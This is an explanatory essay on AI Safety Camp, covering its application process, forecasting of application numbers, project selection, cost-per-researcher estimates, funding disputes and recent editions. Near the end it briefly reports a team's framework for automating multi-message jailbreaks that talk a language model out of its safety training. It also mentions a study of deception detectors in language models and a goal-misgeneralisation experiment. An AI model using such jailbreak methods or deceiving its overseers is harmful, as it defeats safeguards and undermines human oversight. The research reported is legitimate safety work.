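An applicant who has only a few hundred words benefits greatly from knowing what the reviewer already believes, a point Linsefors returned to in later comments on networks. It is very hard to explain in 500 words how a project would do any good when you don't know who will read it. There isn't room for everything, so the applicant has to guess what to cut, and knowing the reader better makes that guess easier.

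Linsefors quoted Alexander's description of a typical bad application, which might spend five paragraphs explaining that depression is a serious disease and then a sentence or two on fighting it with some kind of web app. Linsefors hadn't made this exact mistake but was fairly sure of having made a subtler version, from not knowing what the evaluator would find obvious. Alexander thought some applicants had missed the basic point that somebody has to do some specific thing between receiving the money and solving the problem. Even an applicant who knows nothing about the reader can explain what that thing is.

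Linsefors got past rejection by meeting people. Moving to London and joining a shared house of effective altruists had a "huge impact", because it led to the guidance behind Linsefors's first successful grant application. Linsefors thinks people closer to the centre of the community learn practical things that outsiders don't, such as how funders assess applications and what particular evaluators like or doubt. Funders have some reason to keep this private, since applicants could use it to tell them what they want to hear. This limits how fully funders can follow Linsefors's earlier advice to publish their criteria.

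Linsefors was answering a post that played down the importance of networking, and thought only someone in the San Francisco Bay Area or possibly London could have written it. The post was apparently Ozy Brennan's *You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists*, or an earlier version of it. Brennan argues that there is no single inner circle, and that joining one would bring party invitations, not job offers. In every effective altruist workplace Brennan has dealt with, managers hire whoever they think can do the work, often after a trial task that they mark without knowing whose it is. Brennan advises people who want a research job to do some research and post it where employers will read it.

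Brennan accepts that networking matters, and that people often hire from their own networks for sensitive posts because a CV can't show whether someone is kind and reliable. Brennan and Linsefors still disagree, partly because Brennan is mostly asking whether reviewers favour their friends, while Linsefors is pointing out that friends teach each other how to apply. Hiding applicants' names stops reviewers from favouring friends, but applicants whose friends taught them how to apply keep that advantage. A trial task reduces both advantages because the employer sees the work itself, but grant applicants usually have to persuade someone before the work exists. Linsefors's case is only one example, though it fits the problem closely.

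Linsefors also found that the need for contacts changes over time. The big effective altruism conferences had once been very valuable, but by the time of the comment Linsefors no longer bothered to go, even to a nearby one where admission was certain. Linsefors now worried about getting into ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory that mattered for Linsefors's research.

### The last 36 hours

In a competitive process, an applicant's chances also depend on how many others apply. Linsefors's rule for predicting this is that applications trickle in steadily and then double on the last day. An organiser who knows the daily average can therefore estimate the final number early and decide whether to advertise more.

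AI Safety Camp set a deadline of Sunday 17 November 2024 for people who wanted to join a team in the 2025 camp. When that day began in London, 172 applications had come in. Doubling this gives 344, and the camp received 356 on time, so the rule was only about 3% off. (With late applications, the total was 370.)

The "last day" in this calculation lasted 36 hours. If organisers name a date but no hour, many applicants assume they have until the date ends everywhere on Earth, which is noon the next day in London. Linsefors learned this as a new organiser in a time zone one hour ahead of London, when a steady stream of "late" applications stopped abruptly at 1 p.m. Linsefors has counted the last day roughly this way ever since, and so didn't choose the 36 hours to make the 2025 figures fit.

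The rule was less useful as an early warning. Linsefors's first estimate for the same camp was around 200 because advertising had started slowly, and Remmelt Ellen's reminders then brought in many more people towards the end. The accurate forecast came only when the last day began, which was too late for much extra advertising. The pattern also means that about half of applicants wait until the end. Waiting does them no harm when everyone has the same deadline, but they could easily miss out on a place at an event like the one where Linsefors took the first 20 qualified people.

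## How does AI Safety Camp train people, and what has it achieved?

For each edition, AISC first recruits people who want to lead a project, then people to join their teams. In 2018, participants worked out their topics after they were accepted. Now each project is described in writing before anyone applies to join it.

For its tenth edition, which ran online from January to April 2025, AI Safety Camp (AISC) invited proposals from anyone with some research experience. A year of a PhD or an earlier AISC was enough. The idea didn't have to be original, but the lead had to understand it and know why it was worth doing. Everyone who applied by the September deadline got at least one call with an organiser, and then had until 20 October to improve the plan. The organisers judged only the improved version. Leads could therefore learn that they had left out something important before the decision,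 which avoids much of the trouble Linsefors had seen in ordinary applications.

In the AI Safety Camp template for these plans, leads describe the first step, what could go wrong, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. They also say what the project will produce, such as a paper or a web tool. They write for potential team members, since the organisers publish the accepted plans.

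People can then apply to as many projects as they like. Each lead interviews the promising applicants and picks a team, usually of three to five people including the lead. After an opening weekend in January, the teams meet weekly for about fifteen weeks and present their results in late April. Everyone works at least ten hours a week. Teams can carry on afterwards, but the organisers recommend against promising this at the start.

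Some of these rules are recent. For the ninth edition, in 2024, AI Safety Camp required only five hours a week from members and let a lead run two projects, though it recommended against doing so. A year later, everyone had to commit ten hours a week and nobody could lead two projects. In the discussion of the AI Safety Camp call for applicants, Linsefors explained why members can likewise officially join only one team. People who had joined two usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Linsefors added that participants may still help other teams unofficially. Some apparently did, since the AI Safety Camp list of results from that edition credits several people on two teams.

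### Which projects are worth running?

The organisers ask how a project would make the world safer if it succeeded, and whether a remote team could do it in three months. They also consider whether the lead will follow through and whether the project could do harm, usually by making AI more capable.

Linsefors applied these tests generously. In the comments on Remmelt Ellen's January 2024 fundraising post, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors described accepting any project with a reasonable plan, consistent assumptions and no large downside. The only strict requirement was a theory of change, an explanation of how the work could reduce the risk from AI. Linsefors discussed this with the lead of every project Linsefors accepted.

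Linsefors had tried many research directions, often changed opinion about them, and thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment. On this view, people should follow their own ideas, and organisers who pick only the projects they find promising may exclude the one that matters. Linsefors also argued that participants are adults who can read a plan and decide for themselves whether it is worth their time. Linsefors took seriously that one participant in the previous camp had regretted joining, but had met many more alumni who were glad they came.

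The argument for variety is strong as long as nobody knows which approach will work. The argument about adults is weaker, because even a detailed plan does little to help beginners tell a good research question from a bad one.

### Leads who are still learning

MATS relies on a few well-known mentors, so their time is its scarcest resource. AISC lets almost anyone with some research experience apply to lead a project, so it can run many more projects. The ninth edition had 130 participants on 26 projects.

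The drawback, as Linsefors acknowledged, is that some leads are learning on the job along with everyone else. Linsefors thinks the camp can manage this because a lead doesn't have to be a mentor. Leads suggest a project, plan it and keep it moving, which is easier than guiding someone's development as a researcher. The written plan helps, and so does the rule that leads must do some of the work themselves. They put in more time than a famous mentor would, and in return they get help with a project they already cared about.

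Linsefors put the cost of AISC at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost about $50,000, including stipends, so one place at MATS would cost as much as 17 to 83 places at AISC. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended both, found MATS more useful but thought AISC was well worth its much lower cost. AISC is also open to people who can't leave a job or move to another city for three months.

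Interviews from early 2022 suggest that inexperienced leads may not be such a handicap. Charlie Steiner (2022), in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, talked to a sample of participants and mentors and was surprised by how little the mentoring had mattered. Most mentors couldn't spare many hours, so the teams made their own decisions and used the mentor mainly for occasional advice and proofreading. Because most mentors were so little involved, the interviews are weak evidence about what a committed one would add. Employers also rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, so a reference from an unknown lead will probably help less in getting a job than one from a MATS mentor.

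### What does a new researcher cost?

The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the people who had become AI safety researchers because of it. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, did the investigation. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. They and the organisers could comment on a draft.

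Only 24 people answered the survey, about 10% of all participants. Four said AISC had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Satisfied people may have been more likely to reply. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for four of 249 participants, or 1.6%.

To get round this problem, Arb traced the careers of 101 participants in camps four to six, whether or not they had answered the survey. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time since the camp, not counting the camp project and any follow-up. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction. Holton estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. With a sample this small, eight people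 out of 101 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The cost follows from simple division. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and took the organisers' proposed budgets:

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

For comparison, they found that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for someone to spend a year learning to do this research and about $80,000 for a year of a researcher's work.

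The estimate that makes AISC look like a bargain next to these figures has no comparison group. People who apply to AISC are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have become researchers anyway. If a share f of them would have, the cost of each additional researcher is the figure in the table divided by 1 − f. The range becomes $12,000 to $120,000 if f is one half, and $60,000 to $600,000 if f is nine tenths, in which case AISC is no longer a bargain. Arb's last step makes such a high share less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people with no research record can still be determined to get one.

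The budget also leaves out the participants' time. At ten hours a week, 100 people put in about 15,000 hours over a camp, or 1,500 to 3,000 hours per new researcher. But Arb's count of publications misses people who went into advocacy or policy without publishing, and people who would have become researchers anyway but got there sooner.

The value of a new researcher is even harder to estimate. In the comments, Holton first assumed that each one costs $30,000 and does ten years of research, which gives 333 years of research per million dollars. A commenter pointed out that Holton was comparing this figure with a model that discounts future work by 20% a year and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton cut the estimate to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people start would halve that.

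### The pipeline model

Ryan Kidd of MATS made a different objection, also in the comments on Arb's assessment. Kidd sees a research career as a pipeline in which people first learn what the problem is, then become able to work on it and to attract a grant or a job. Some people go through AISC and later MATS, so it's hard to say which programme deserves the credit. Kidd therefore suggested judging each programme by how well it serves its own stage, and giving the most money to whichever stage is the bottleneck. Kidd thinks the main shortage is of people who can train others. MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, so counting the people it brings into the field would miss much of its value.

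Linsefors agreed that the two programmes do different things but refused to assign AISC a stage in a pipeline, because "that's not how the world actually work". AISC participants have all heard of AI safety but otherwise differ widely in experience. Someone who had led a project one year joined another team as an ordinary member the next. A pipeline diagram would show this as a step backwards, but Linsefors saw it as lending expertise to a project that could use it. Linsefors also complained that such diagrams make programmes look interchangeable, or like better and worse versions of one thing. Linsefors had no neat alternative model and suspected that any would be about as bad.

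Linsefors is right that people don't all move in a straight line, but Kidd's advice doesn't require them to. A funder can ask which kind of help is scarcest without assuming that each person needs every kind in order. Linsefors offers no other way to choose which kind to fund. Linsefors has also argued that AISC supports people whom MATS doesn't yet recognise, because some of them get into MATS later, which is close to a pipeline argument. The camp's organisers also used the pipeline picture when they asked for money in December 2024, describing the camp as "part incubator and part talent funnel".

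### What participants got out of it

Steiner's interviews suggest that a count of new researchers measures only part of what the camp does. Before the interviews, Steiner had guessed that 35% of the camp's value lay in signalling (showing employers what a participant can do) and 25% in the research itself. Afterwards Steiner put 35% on testing whether research suited the participant, 30% on signalling and only 15% on the research. Ellen thought this split about right for the first five camps. Some people discovered that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counted as a success. They count as failures in Arb's figures, although it took them only three months of part-time work to find out.

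The camp has also occasionally produced important research. Its best-known result is probably the 2021 paper on goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

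The AI Safety Camp appeal of December 2024 lists $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. Two projects received about two thirds of this, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical team received. The appeal also lists dozens of jobs that alumni later got. One was at OpenAI, and the organisers said they considered such jobs harmful on balance.

Several alumni say they would not be where they are without the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, who later collaborated with Linsefors on superposition, thought that without AISC there was a good chance of never becoming a safety researcher. Bushnaq also reported that four of the six people on the interpretability team at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had attended the camp. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AISC project, guessed that the camp had led to full-time work in the field at least a year sooner. Leech valued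 the "hero licence", the encouragement to think one was allowed to try. These accounts give a better sense of how the camp helps than Arb's numbers do, but most come from the camp's appeals or the comments on them, where disappointed participants are less likely to appear.

### Why was the money so hard to find?

AI Safety Camp had received grants from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. It set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed the money back, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. In January 2024 they said they couldn't volunteer again, and asked for at least $28,000.

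Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for good reason. Kwa pointed out that newer programmes had more prestige and that only two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2022 or later. Linsefors answered that the list left out what alumni had published since, and that even after MATS had taken the mentors and participants it wanted, there were still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring.

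Kwa also compared one camp team's post with one of Kwa's own and judged the team's slightly worse, although it had taken 24 weeks of work and Kwa's had taken nine. A member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15 weeks, worked part-time by beginners who were learning the subject as they went. That seems a respectable result for a training programme but a poor one for a research group.

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund by reading the proposals for 2023 instead of relying on past results. He found almost none of the projects exciting, thought the leads were much weaker than in earlier years, and recommended against a grant. This is a serious criticism, because Arb's careers data came from camps held before the format changed. But it is also one person's judgement of research plans, and Linsefors had designed the selection so that projects wouldn't depend on such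 a judgement.

The dispute resumed a year later, this time mostly about Ellen. Ellen believes that nobody could keep fully autonomous AI safe, because it would affect the world in more ways than any control system could detect and correct. Habryka said that Ellen made incomprehensible arguments with great confidence, and reported hearing several people hesitate to join the camp for this reason. Ellen replied that critics were judging the argument without saying where it failed, and that mathematicians were working on a formal version. The AISC team that worked on the formal version later described its results as a first, exploratory step.

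Unlike Ellen, Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible, but wants more time for it and so welcomes projects that would slow AI down. Each organiser could accept projects independently, and Ellen had accepted none that Linsefors would have rejected. Bushnaq had argued with Ellen at length during the sixth camp, remained unconvinced, and still thought the camp excellent. This is decent evidence that Ellen's opinions hadn't made the projects worse. The camp's reputation had still suffered, and Linsefors admitted that Ellen's image was making it harder to get funding. But Linsefors said that there would be no AISC without Ellen, and that worried donors could give anonymously.

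Others suggested making the camp more attractive to prominent researchers, who might judge it by its weakest project. Linsefors replied that the camp wasn't looking for such researchers, who can find collaborators through MATS or a forum post.

In January 2025, John Salter asked in the comments on Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* whether stipends made up over 80% of the camp's cost and brought under 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that stipends were 76% of the fully funded budget and agreed that they brought not much more than 20% of the value. If so, a camp without stipends would give about 80% of the value for 24% of the money. Linsefors put stipends last in the budget for this reason, but thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably still worth paying.

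### The camp since 2025

The tenth edition produced both kinds of output that the critics argued about. One team built a framework for automating attempts to talk a language model out of its safety training, and found that attempts spread over several messages worked better than those made in a single message. Another tested simple detectors of deception inside language models and submitted a workshop paper after about six weeks. Abram Demski, an established researcher, gave weekly talks and individual sessions to a team of four, two of whom became co-authors of a paper. A much larger team of 23 studied how models learn differential equations and reported only preliminary findings. Activists handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week.

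The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026 without Linsefors as an organiser. Robert Kralisch, whom Linsefors had recommended, oversaw the technical projects, and Ellen oversaw those aimed at stopping or pausing AI. The camp now called its leads "project leads" because many projects weren't research. It had no money for stipends when it invited leads to apply. The projects ranged from a YouTube channel to a simulated market in permits for training large models. At least six of the leads had been ordinary team members a year earlier. The camp is evidently good at producing its own leads, which helps it grow, but newcomers often learn from people who were new themselves the year before.

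For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover salaries and project costs, and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead and hire another organiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match donations up to a limit until 31 March 2026. At Arb's rates, $126,000 and 100 participants would mean $12,600 to $25,200 per new researcher, without adjusting for those who would have become researchers anyway. The organisers also promised to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously, which partly addresses Habryka's criticism and moves the camp slightly away from Linsefors's willingness to try everything.
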